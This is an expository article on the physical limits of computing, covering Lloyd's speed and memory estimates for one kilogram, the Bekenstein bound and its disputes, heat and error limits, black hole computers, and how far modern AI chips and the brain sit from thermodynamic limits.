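The simplest operation is NOT, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Lloyd showed how to perform it on a qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states that can also be in combinations of them. The right interaction flips the qubit in exactly h/4E, the minimum. The Toffoli gate, which is enough for any logical computation, can run at the same rate, so Lloyd took 4E/h, or equivalently 2E/πħ, as the maximum number of operations per second. For one kilogram:

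2mc²/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Dividing the energy among many gates does not change the maximum total speed. If N gates share the energy E equally, each performs at most 4E/(Nh) operations per second, so together they perform at most 4E/h. The division does affect which problems the machine handles well, because some problems can be split into parts that run in parallel and others must be solved step by step. In practice the energy would have to be divided, because a single gate with all of it would take 2 × 10^-51 seconds per operation, far below the roughly 10^-43 seconds at which physicists expect their present theories to fail.

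The figures for one kilogram differ by small factors, mainly because they count different things:

| Limit | Formula | Rate for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second |
| Margolus and Levitin, long sequences | 2mc²/h | 2.7 × 10^50 distinguishable states per second |
| Lloyd, simple gates | 4mc²/h | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second |

A much larger uncertainty comes from using the whole of mc². Margolus and Levitin specify that if a system can't fall below a certain energy, only the energy above that minimum counts. This applies to ordinary matter while its atoms stay intact, because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles. A one-kilogram machine with a million joules of usable energy would be limited to 6 × 10^39 simple operations per second, about 90 billion times fewer than Lloyd's figure. Lloyd acknowledges that conventional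 laptops use only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy for logic and billions of electrons to store a single bit. Some laboratory quantum gates reach the theorem's limit, but for the energy of the interaction that drives the gate, not the energy in the mass of the equipment. How much memory Lloyd's computer would have, and whether it could survive its own heat and errors, are separate problems.

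Many physicists later treated the theorem as a limit on all computing. Michael Frank, in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, proposed that energy might simply be the rate at which a physical system performs elementary quantum computation. In 2009 Levitin and Toffoli proved that no system can beat the Mandelstam–Tamm and Margolus–Levitin limits combined, and that only an equal combination of two energy levels reaches both. Schenkman, in *The ultimate speed limit for computers*, reported Levitin and Toffoli's view that no technology could get past this limit, and quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called such limits "sort of an absolute ceiling".

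### Operations that barely change the state

The theorem limits how often a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from the previous one, so it limits computation only if every operation has to produce such a state. Cottrell and Montero point out that this is true of a classical computer, whose memory must always contain definite 0s and 1s. A quantum computer can work with states that overlap, and a small change of state can take much less time than a complete flip.

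*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives an example that needs only one qubit. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s. It must answer either 0 or 100, and the answer is correct if it is not the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 200. If the remainder is 0, the only correct answer is 100, but if the remainder is 37, either answer is correct.

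A classical computer must keep a running count, and each 1 flips at least one bit of its memory. The qubit can be a particle whose spin points in some direction. Each 1 triggers a magnetic pulse that turns the spin by 1.8 degrees. This is a hundredth of the half-turn that separates two distinguishable states, so it takes a hundredth of the time that a half-turn would take with a pulse of the same strength. At the end, one measurement tests whether the spin points in its original direction. A "yes" rules out a half-turn, so the remainder is not 100, while a "no" rules out a return to the start, so the remainder is not 0.

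The qubit therefore handles each 1 a hundred times faster than the limit for a classical memory allows. However, measuring the qubit gives only the answer to this one question, not the count. Small errors in the angle also build up. Sinitsyn estimated that the trapped-ion qubits of the time could process about 10,000 digits with a 10 per cent chance of error in the worst case, or about 1 per cent with three qubits and a majority vote. The task is artificial, but it shows that the minimum time for a flip is not a minimum time for every useful step.

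Cottrell and Montero describe an even simpler exception. Quantum mechanics allows an interaction that takes a system directly from its starting state to any chosen distinguishable state in time h/4E, no matter how many gates a computer would need to produce that state. Such an interaction is of little use for computing, because whoever builds it must already know the final state.

### Jordan's counterexample

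*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a design that runs any quantum program without anyone needing to know the answer in advance. It builds on a machine the physicist Richard Feynman proposed in the 1980s.

The machine has a set of data qubits and a clock. The clock is a row of qubits of which exactly one is 1, and the position of that 1 records how many gates the machine has completed. When the 1 moves from position 7 to position 8, the machine applies the program's eighth gate to the data qubits. If the 1 moves back, the machine undoes that gate.

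In quantum mechanics the 1 can be spread over a stretch of the row, forming a wavepacket that travels along it. If the packet is narrow, each step takes it somewhere new and the machine enters a new distinguishable state. Jordan instead makes the packet about as wide as the whole program. A packet that wide hardly changes when it advances by one gate, just as a kilometre-long wave that advances by a metre still covers almost the same water.

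A wide packet would normally start with some of its gates already done and finish with others still to do. Jordan avoids this by adding G idle steps before a program of G gates and G more after it. The packet starts on the first set of idle steps, where the data qubits hold the input, crosses the program, and stops on the last set, where they hold the output. The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, one at the start, one in the middle and one at the end, regardless of how many gates the program has.

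Wide, smooth packets also have very little energy. In Jordan's first version, both the average energy and its spread fall in proportion to 1/G², while the running time grows in proportion to G². Energy multiplied by time therefore stays about the same however long the program is. If every gate needed its own distinguishable state, this product would have to grow in proportion to G. In Jordan's machine, the whole program takes about as long as the minimum time for flipping a single bit with the same energy. (Jordan quotes the Margolus–Levitin theorem with h/2E, the value for long sequences, in place of h/4E. The factor of two makes no difference to the argument.)

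Two further problems are manageable. The packet spreads as it travels, so a final measurement may find some gates unfinished. Jordan calculated that 2G idle steps at each end would give at least an 88 per cent chance of finding the program complete. Such a small spread in energy also makes the time of each gate very uncertain, but the clock keeps the gates in order because these uncertainties are linked. If the seventh gate comes late, so does the eighth.

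The design also uses fairly realistic interactions. They involve at most four qubits at a time, and Jordan showed how to lay out the machine on a flat grid so that only nearby qubits interact.

### What could restore a limit

Jordan's result concerns speed relative to energy and does not by itself show how to build an arbitrarily fast computer. If the strength of each interaction stays fixed, the first version performs fewer gates per second as the program gets longer, but its energy falls even faster. A second version keeps a constant speed while its spread in energy falls in proportion to 1/G. Making either version ever faster at constant energy would require ever stronger interactions. Jordan left open whether a machine could have unlimited speed with both its energy and its interactions limited, so a cap on the strength of interactions might be enough to restore a limit on speed.

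The length of the program a kilogram of matter could run is also limited, because the basic clock needs a qubit for every gate. Jordan found ways to shorten the clock, but they require more qubits to interact at once, and he did not find one that limits interactions to neighbouring qubits.

The most direct way to recover a limit is to account for how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can transmit it. Jordan suggested this in a press release from NIST, the US standards institute where he worked. Two qubits cannot complete a joint operation before a signal has crossed the distance between them. If there are ρ qubits per cubic metre and signals travel at speed v, neighbours are about ρ^(−1/3) metres apart, so a gate between them takes at least about ρ^(−1/3)/v seconds.

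For example, a kilogram of silicon has about 2 × 10^25 atoms, roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart. Light crosses that gap in about 8 × 10^-19 seconds. If each atom held one qubit and neighbouring atoms worked in pairs, the kilogram could perform at most about 10^43 operations per second, some 50 million times fewer than Lloyd's figure. This calculation does not use the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but it assumes one qubit per atom, so the limit applies to a type of device and not to matter in general.

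Denser matter would raise this cap. Jordan suggests that the limit on density may come from gravity, through results such as the Bekenstein bound on memory. He also warns against simply combining that bound with the speed of light to get a maximum clock speed, because it may be unclear what it means for two qubits to be neighbours where quantum effects of gravity are strong.

### Later work and the present standing of the figure

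Cottrell and Montero reached the same issue by studying black holes. Some theorists conjecture that the number of gates needed to produce a black hole's quantum state grows with a quantity calculated from the space-time inside it. These theorists had used Lloyd's rate as a maximum for this growth, but some large charged black holes appeared to exceed it. Cottrell and Montero showed that if the gates act one after another, each barely changes the state of a large black hole. Lloyd's premise then fails, so exceeding his rate would not break any known law.

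Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, keep the original limit of at most 2Et/πħ operations in a time t for a system with energy E. They use the product of energy and time to measure how much computation a task requires, but do not discuss Jordan's design, in which the number of gates can grow without increasing that product. Their limit holds if an operation means a flip to a fully distinguishable state, but not in general if it means one gate of a program.

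Their paper also accounts for error correction, which bears on Jordan's design. Jordan's machine is free of noise, and in 2017 he did not know whether such a low-energy machine could be made to tolerate errors. If each correction forced the machine into a new distinguishable state, the old speed limit could apply again to any computer that had to work reliably. This possibility is a reason to take the limit seriously for real machines, but it does not prove that the limit applies to them.

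Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is therefore a true maximum for one kilogram if the computer stores definite 0s and 1s and changes at least one of them at every step. This maximum is probably very generous, because it treats all the mass as usable energy. For quantum computers, the figure is a well-motivated estimate. A kilogram might in principle run more gates per second than that, and any proof that it cannot would have to consider more than its energy.

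## How much one kilogram could store, and whether it could run

Physics also limits how much memory fits into a given space. The Bekenstein bound limits one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd counted the states that the same energy could take in the same space and got only 2 × 10^31 bits, about 75 billion times fewer. Both figures treat the whole mass as usable energy. A machine that used all of Lloyd's memory at the maximum speed of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second would consist of radiation at 590 million kelvins and would give off about as much heat as the Sun.

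### Lowering a box into a black hole

If someone throws a box of hot gas into a black hole, the entropy of the gas vanishes from the outside world, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the black hole gains entropy in proportion to the area of its horizon, the surface from within which nothing can escape. Stephen Hawking's work in 1974 fixed the amount at one bit for every 7 × 10^-70 square metres.

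The bound follows from asking whether this gain is always large enough. The physicist Raphael Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, goes through the argument, which Bekenstein published in 1981. Take a box of radius R with a total energy E, including the energy in its mass. An experimenter tries to get rid of the box's entropy while enlarging the black hole as little as possible:

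1. Lower the box slowly towards the black hole on a string. Its weight can drive a generator far away, so it has less energy left to add to the hole. A box with no size could hang right at the horizon and would have none left.
2. A real box touches the horizon when its centre is still a distance R away. It can then still add an energy of ER/2r, where r is the radius of the black hole.
3. Drop the box. The black hole gains mass, and the area of its horizon grows by 8πGER/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. The radius of the black hole cancels out.
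4. The larger horizon has more entropy, by 2πkER/ħc. By the second law, this must be at least as much as the entropy that disappeared with the box.

A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres and a kilogram has 9.0 × 10^16 joules of energy, so the limit is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Doubling either the radius or the energy doubles the limit. Bekenstein and Schiffer concluded that information must take up space and have weight.

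The gravitational constant cancels out too, so the bound applies to ordinary objects far from any black hole. A later analysis, *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013), traces the bound to quantum mechanics and special relativity alone.

### The area bound

Gravity also limits how much information a region can hold, and this limit depends only on the region's size. If a ball of matter had more entropy than a black hole with the same surface area, adding matter until the ball collapsed into such a black hole would reduce the total entropy, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The limit therefore grows with the region's surface area, not its volume. Physicists call it the holographic bound, because a hologram also records a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface.

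The area bound for a one-litre sphere is 6.7 × 10^67 bits. Only a black hole could hold that much, and one that size has the mass of seven Earths. The Bekenstein bound for a single kilogram is far tighter.

The simple form of the area bound fails for large regions of an expanding universe. In 1999 Bousso proposed a more general version, which limits the entropy of the matter that light rays pass through as they converge from a surface. He later showed that a stronger form implies the Bekenstein bound where gravity is weak. Matter bends light, so a beam of parallel rays passing through it narrows by an area proportional to ER, and this loss of area limits the matter's entropy. The area bound is still a conjecture in general, though physicists have proved versions of it for weak gravity.

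### The dispute over the Bekenstein bound

Physicists argued through the 1980s and 1990s about whether the thought experiment proves the bound. William Unruh and Robert Wald pointed out that radiation near the horizon would push the box upward, so the experimenter could not extract as much energy as Bekenstein assumed. Known quantum physics would then protect the second law without any new limit on entropy. Bousso later concluded that they were right, but that the properties of quantum fields responsible for this look like a coincidence unless one starts from gravity.

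Others looked for systems that break the bound. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) collects many candidates and shows that whether they break it depends on how one defines the entropy, the energy and the radius. For example, quantum fields in some cavities have negative energy, which makes the bound negative while the entropy is zero. Bekenstein replied that the energy must include the cavity's walls, whose mass more than offsets the negative energy. Including the walls removes the counterexample but makes it almost impossible to find a system that comes close to the bound.

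The radius is harder to define. The electron in a hydrogen atom has a tiny probability of being arbitrarily far from the nucleus, so no finite sphere encloses the atom. Page proposed using the radius of the smallest sphere outside which every measurement gives the same results as in empty space. With that definition, the bound fails for a state that is almost certainly empty space but has a small probability q of containing something. As q shrinks, the state's energy falls in proportion to q, while its entropy falls more slowly, in proportion to q log(1/q). In Page's example, the violation appears only when 2πER/ħc is below about 0.0001, whereas for a kilogram in a litre that quantity is about 10^42.

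The best-known objection to the bound is that it would fail if there were enough particle species. Imagine that nature had n kinds of photon, identical except for a label. A box containing one photon of unknown kind has an entropy of log₂ n bits, but its energy is the same however large n is, so with enough kinds the entropy exceeds the bound. If the box's radius equals the photon's wavelength, the bound is 57 bits, and exceeding it would take about 10^17 kinds. The usual reply was that nature has only a few kinds of low-mass particle, which is true but does not explain why the bound should hold.

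Horacio Casini gave a better answer in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008). In quantum field theory, empty space is noisy for anyone who can measure only part of it, because the fields inside a region are entangled with those outside. This noise has infinite entropy, so Casini counted only the entropy that an object adds to that of empty space. His upper limit on this added entropy is a sum over the object's energy, with each portion weighted in proportion to its distance from the region's boundary. For a compact object with energy E at a distance R from the boundary, the limit is 2πER/ħc.

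The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how well an observer inside the region can distinguish the object from empty space. Relative entropy equals the energy term minus the extra entropy. It is never negative, so the extra entropy cannot exceed the energy term.

This also solves the species problem, as Donald Marolf, Djordje Minic and Simon Ross found for a special case in 2003. The noise of empty space includes particles of every kind. The more kinds there are, the more often the noise alone produces a particle like the one in the box, and the less an unknown kind adds to the entropy. The extra entropy levels off at the bound no matter how many kinds exist.

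Casini's proof is widely accepted, but the extra entropy is not quite the same as the amount of information a memory can hold, and it can even be negative. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) say that the general reading of the bound as a limit on information is folklore rather than established fact. They tested this reading on a communication problem in which the sender can act anywhere in space and sends a message by choosing among many kinds of particle, while the receiver can measure only half of space.

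In this problem ordinary bits and qubits obey the bound, but the number of "zero-bits" the sender can transmit grows without limit as the number of particle kinds increases. A zero-bit is a weaker resource than a qubit because it lets the receiver test whether a quantum message matches any one chosen candidate, but not read the message in full. Hayden and Wang then restricted the sender as well, so that sender and receiver shared only a strip of space, and found that the bound held for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its memory inside the same box is more like this second case.

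Mathematicians have since proved other precise versions. *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) credits Roberto Longo with showing that the relative entropy is at most 2πER/ħc, which differs from Casini's statement. In *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets* (2026), Hollands, Longo and Morsella proved a version for waves entirely inside a region. If a wave crosses the region's edge, the limit needs a correction that depends on the wave's value there. *Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States* (2025) extends the result to states that are only approximately inside the region, and notes that the bound limits how well one can tell a state from empty space, not the state's entropy.

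The bound holds in several exact forms, though none covers every meaning of "information". For a kilogram in a litre, the remaining doubts make little practical difference, because matter and radiation have far fewer possible states than the bound allows.

### Lloyd's count of states

A system with N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits. Lloyd estimated N by imagining the litre full of thermal radiation, which has about the most entropy that a given energy can have in a given volume if gravity is weak. If the radiation consists only of photons, 9.0 × 10^16 joules in a litre corresponds to a temperature T of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvins. The radiation's entropy is 4E/3T, so its capacity is

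4E/(3kT ln 2) = 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

The two limits differ so much because of the energy each bit needs. At the Bekenstein bound, each bit would have only 5.6 × 10^-26 joules. A photon with so little energy has a wavelength of 3.5 metres, which is far too long to fit in the one-litre box. The box has room for a limited number of wave patterns at each wavelength, so storing more bits requires shorter, more energetic waves. In Lloyd's computer, a typical wavelength is about a quarter of the width of an atom, and each bit has about 4 × 10^-15 joules.

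In Page's general formula, the entropy of thermal radiation, as a fraction of the Bekenstein bound, is inversely proportional to the fourth root of 2πER/ħc. For a kilogram in a litre, the fraction is 1.3 × 10^-11, which matches Lloyd's figure. Black holes reach the bound exactly, but other systems come near it only if they have very little energy or are very small.

Lloyd's count is an estimate because it depends on which particles exist. It is slightly too low because it omits neutrinos, gravitons, and the electrons and positrons that begin to appear near this temperature. But even 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

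The Bekenstein bound is more famous because it needs only a size and an energy, and because it connects information with gravity. Bousso credits Bekenstein's ideas with much of the later work on quantum gravity, but Bekenstein told him that he meant the bound as a "rule of thumb". The thermal count is a better guide to how much a kilogram could store, because a design could satisfy the Bekenstein bound and still need billions of times more states than the litre has.

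### Heat and errors

To use all this memory, the computer would have to turn its matter entirely into radiation. In every reaction physicists have observed, the number of protons and neutrons, minus the number of their antiparticles, stays the same, so ordinary matter doesn't turn entirely into radiation. Lloyd set this rule aside, arguing that a black hole could break it by forming and evaporating.

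Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang. The litre would hold as much energy as about 21 million tonnes of TNT, and the radiation's pressure on the walls would be more than a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. The machine would also have to control this radiation completely, because a working computer must be in one definite state at every step, even if its contents would look random to an outsider.

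Lloyd's nearest real example is a collision between two heavy nuclei in the collider at Brookhaven. He estimates that the collision performs about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits in 10^-25 seconds. Experimenters could choose the starting states of the nuclei, but they would expect to learn only how nuclei collide.

Even with perfect control of the radiation, errors would limit the machine, because correcting them means erasing bits. Lloyd assumed that the erased bits leave as radiation at the temperature of the memory. A one-litre cube could then get rid of about 7 × 10^40 bits per second through its surface. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in 10^10 operations.

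At that error rate, Lloyd's machine would give off 4.0 × 10^26 watts, which matches Gurses's figure for the Sun's output. The machine would take in and give off the equivalent of its own rest energy every 0.2 nanoseconds, and its power supply would have to convert 4.5 million tonnes of matter into energy every second. If the power supply counts towards the mass, as it did for Bremermann, the machine would be far heavier than one kilogram.

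Releasing the errors into colder surroundings would take less energy but require a larger surface. The number of bits that radiation carries away from each square metre is proportional to the cube of the temperature, so a radiator at 300 kelvins would need about 900 times the surface area of the Earth. Lloyd concluded that the heat from correcting errors is a reason to run the machine below its maximum speed. The machine would therefore reach the theoretical speed limit only if errors were extremely rare.

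### Signal time and parallel work

Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross a litre. If the machine uses all its memory, it divides 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second among 2.1 × 10^31 bits, so each bit flips about once every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. Each bit therefore flips nearly 10 billion times before a signal can cross the machine. During one flip, light travels about a tenth of the width of an atom.

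A machine like this must be highly parallel, meaning that its parts must do most of their work without waiting for each other. It would suit a search in which each region tests its own candidates and reports only successes. A long calculation in which every step needs a result from the far side of the machine could run at only about three billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary processor.

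Lloyd's computer could do serial work faster by putting more of its energy into a few gates close together. Making the whole computer smaller also shortens signal delays but reduces its memory.

The ratio of signal time to flip time also limits the error rate a machine can tolerate, which is at most about 2 divided by this ratio. Erased bits cannot leave faster than light, so a machine that flips its bits 10^10 times in the time light takes to cross it can remove only a tiny fraction of the bits it processes.

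### At the density of a black hole

A kilogram compressed into a black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton. Its energy is the same, so by Lloyd's formula it still performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory shrinks to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes. A signal can now travel round the horizon in less time than one bit takes to flip, so the machine is fully serial, meaning that every part can use results from every other part at each step.

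In principle, someone could program a black hole by choosing the matter that forms it. The answer would come out in Hawking radiation, through which a black hole loses mass and eventually evaporates. This works only if evaporation preserves information, as many physicists now expect. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds and perform at most about 10^32 operations in that time.

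A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. One with the mass of the Sun would take 2 × 10^67 years to evaporate, and Reilly and Lloyd note that only very small black holes could finish a useful computation within a human lifetime.

Reilly and Lloyd also give two reasons why even a small black hole may be impossible to use. The first is that the number of operations in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only with the square, so records of its errors would fill the memory unless errors were very rare. A one-kilogram black hole would need fewer than roughly one error in 10^15 operations. The second is that the radiation it emits is thoroughly scrambled, and work by Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson suggests that decoding it could be as hard as breaking a cipher. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how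 anyone would program a black hole or read its answer.

### Ordinary matter

Lloyd also estimated how much a kilogram of matter could store if its atoms stayed intact. It has about 10^25 nuclei, and each could store one bit, for instance in the direction of its spin. This is about two million times less memory than the radiation could hold, but quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei. Lloyd therefore expected engineers to get closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed.

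To estimate speed, he assumed that the bits interact through the electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons, which allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second. This figure is reasonable, since Lloyd calculates that a gate between two charged particles takes about 215 times as long as light needs to cross the gap between them, which gives about 5 × 10^15 operations per second for atoms a quarter of a nanometre apart. Each bit also needs about the energy of a chemical bond, which ordinary matter can supply.

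Multiplying the two numbers gives about 10^40 operations per second for the kilogram, some 50 billion times fewer than the radiation could perform.

| One kilogram as | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Time for a bit to flip (seconds) | Signal time divided by flip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation in a litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^-20 | 10^10 |
| A black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | 7 × 10^-35 | 0.2 |
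| Ordinary matter in a litre | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^-15 | 3 × 10^5 |

According to Lloyd, the problem with this machine is getting data in and out. Reading all 10^25 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take about 300,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of connections working at once.

He does not work out how to cool it, and cooling looks like the harder problem. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible logic could avoid most of the erasures, but if each operation still released only a millionth of the Landauer limit, the total would be 3 × 10^13 watts. That is more than humanity's average energy supply in 2025, which was 1.9 × 10^13 watts according to Gurses.

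At 10^40 operations per second, a machine with one kilowatt of cooling could release only 10^-37 joules per operation, about 3 × 10^-17 of the Landauer limit. Even if correcting errors were the only source of heat, it could make no more than one error in 3 × 10^16 operations. A reversible machine that runs a thousand times slower releases a thousand times less frictional heat per operation, and so a million times less per second. A kilogram of ordinary matter would therefore probably have to run far below 10^40 operations per second, at whatever speed its cooling allowed.

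## How far today's chips and the brain are from the limits

A leading AI chip of 2026 uses about 10^-13 joules for one 8-bit FLOP, roughly 36 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. Ordinary chip technology could probably become one or two hundred times more efficient, but going much further would take a different kind of machine. The human brain seems to be a few times more efficient than the best chips. But estimates of its processing rate differ by a factor of ten thousand, so its distance from the limits is equally uncertain.

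### Counting the erasures in a FLOP

Comparing a chip with the Landauer limit requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, start from a limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An 8-bit FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. They estimate that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

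The number of erasures per joule is sound, because it matches the Landauer limit at 350 kelvins, a normal temperature for a working chip.

Ten erasures per FLOP is much more doubtful. A multiplier that loses only 8 bits must clear its intermediate results without erasing them, as Bennett's reversible computer does. An ordinary circuit erases bits at nearly every gate. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) counted about 300 transistors in a simple 4-bit multiplier, of which about 30 switch in a typical calculation. To account for control circuits and other overheads, they allow for up to 3,000 switches.

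The number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit FLOP would take between 120 and 12,000 switches. If each switch erases about one bit, the limit falls to between 2.5 × 10^16 and 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/J. Only a machine that is reversible inside its multipliers could get near Davidson and colleagues' figure, though they present it as a limit for non-reversible computing.

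The figure for existing chips was slightly too high in early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP/J. Halving the precision to 8 bits multiplies this by two to four, giving 3 to 6 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

The figure is about right for late 2026. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit FLOP/s. Before the launch, 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put the chip's power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which gives 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J. A whole data centre is less efficient because it must also power networks, ordinary processors and cooling. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips gives 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

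The Rubin chip is about three million times less efficient than the limit of Davidson and colleagues. Counting every switch in the multiplier as an erasure reduces the gap to a factor of between 2,600 and 260,000. Both comparisons use the chip's maximum rate, which real programs rarely reach.

### Where the energy goes

When an ordinary chip discharges a wire, each electron that falls through 0.7 volts, about the supply voltage of today's chips, releases 39 times the Landauer limit as heat. Even an energy-efficient logic gate uses about as much energy as 900 such electrons release.

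Noise explains only a small part of the gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, this happens half the time, so the bit is useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and switches about a tenth of them 1.8 billion times a second, or about 10^19 switches per second. To keep errors down to one a day, each switch needs a barrier of about 55 kT, which is 80 times the Landauer limit. The rest of the energy charges transistors and wires that are much larger than they need to be to resist noise.

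Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for modern chips, which are converted here into multiples of the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins:

| Step | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 200 million |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 10^-12 to 10^-11 | 350 million to 3.5 billion |
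| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

Moving a bit can take far more energy than calculating with it. A wire has about 0.2 picofarads of capacitance per millimetre, and the chip must charge or drain its whole length every time the signal changes. Charging and draining one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts releases about 10^-13 joules of heat, as much as a complete 8-bit FLOP on the Rubin chip.

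Smaller transistors have made this imbalance worse. The energy a transistor uses falls with the square of its width, but the capacitance of a millimetre of wire depends little on how thin the wire is. Ho and colleagues found no real improvement in this capacitance between 2007 and 2022. The total length of wire on a chip has also grown to kilometres. By 2004, wires already accounted for about half of chips' switching energy.

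Main memory is even worse because it lies outside the processor. Each second, Rubin can read 1.92 × 10^13 bytes from its memory and perform 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit FLOPs. To keep its arithmetic units fully occupied, it must use each 8-bit number it reads about 900 times. Programs that reuse their data far less often leave most of those units idle.

Leakage, the current that flows through transistors while they are switched off, was once a serious problem too. With older transistors, it would use about 520 watts in a chip the size of the H100, most of that chip's 700-watt power draw. Engineers largely solved this with fin-shaped transistors, which cut the total to about a hundredth of a watt.

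### The ceiling for present chip technology

Ho and colleagues used this account to estimate how efficient ordinary chips could become. Their formula adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per FLOP, with one wire charged for each. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the supply voltage. They chose an optimistic but possible range for each quantity:

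- Q between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.
- N between 30 and 3,000 for a 4-bit FLOP.
- C between a tenth of today's value and today's value.
- L between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 in the H100.
- V between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit FLOPs gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

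Rubin has room to improve about 130-fold at 16 bits, 120-fold at 8 bits and 240-fold at 4 bits. These numbers differ because halving the precision does not always give the fourfold gain that the formula assumes. If Epoch AI's trend of 40 per cent a year continued, chips would use up this room in 14 to 16 years.

This ceiling depends on guesses about devices, so it is much less certain than the Landauer limit. Its largest uncertainty is the number of switches per FLOP, followed by the voltage, which the formula squares. It also applies only to chips that store bits as electric charge, discard the charge after use, and keep memory separate from logic. Ho and colleagues left out reversible chips, analogue chips, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory, any of which might exceed the ceiling.

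A limit on energy efficiency would also limit how cheap computation can get, though energy was a minor cost when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

### Whether the brain is near its limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At one brain-equivalent, 10^15 FLOP/s, its efficiency is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, about five times that of the Rubin chip. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the brain's efficiency between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, so the chip may already be more efficient.

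In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it is within about one order of magnitude, and that GPUs, the chips used for most AI, are one or two orders from theirs. If he is right, most of the possible improvement in hardware will already have been made by the time an AI matches the brain, leaving little for a sudden leap beyond human ability. He relied partly on this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), when he judged it improbable that an AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

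Cannell measures energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. He says a bit with 0.1 electronvolts flips by accident about one time in a hundred, and a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt. He uses these figures to estimate the minimum energy for the brain's two main jobs, sending signals and combining them.

For signals, he treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's wave. Each tile must receive the bit and pass it on, and each transfer loses about the energy of one bit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, which agrees well with real chips. At about 10 bits per second, the brain's enormous length of wiring would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

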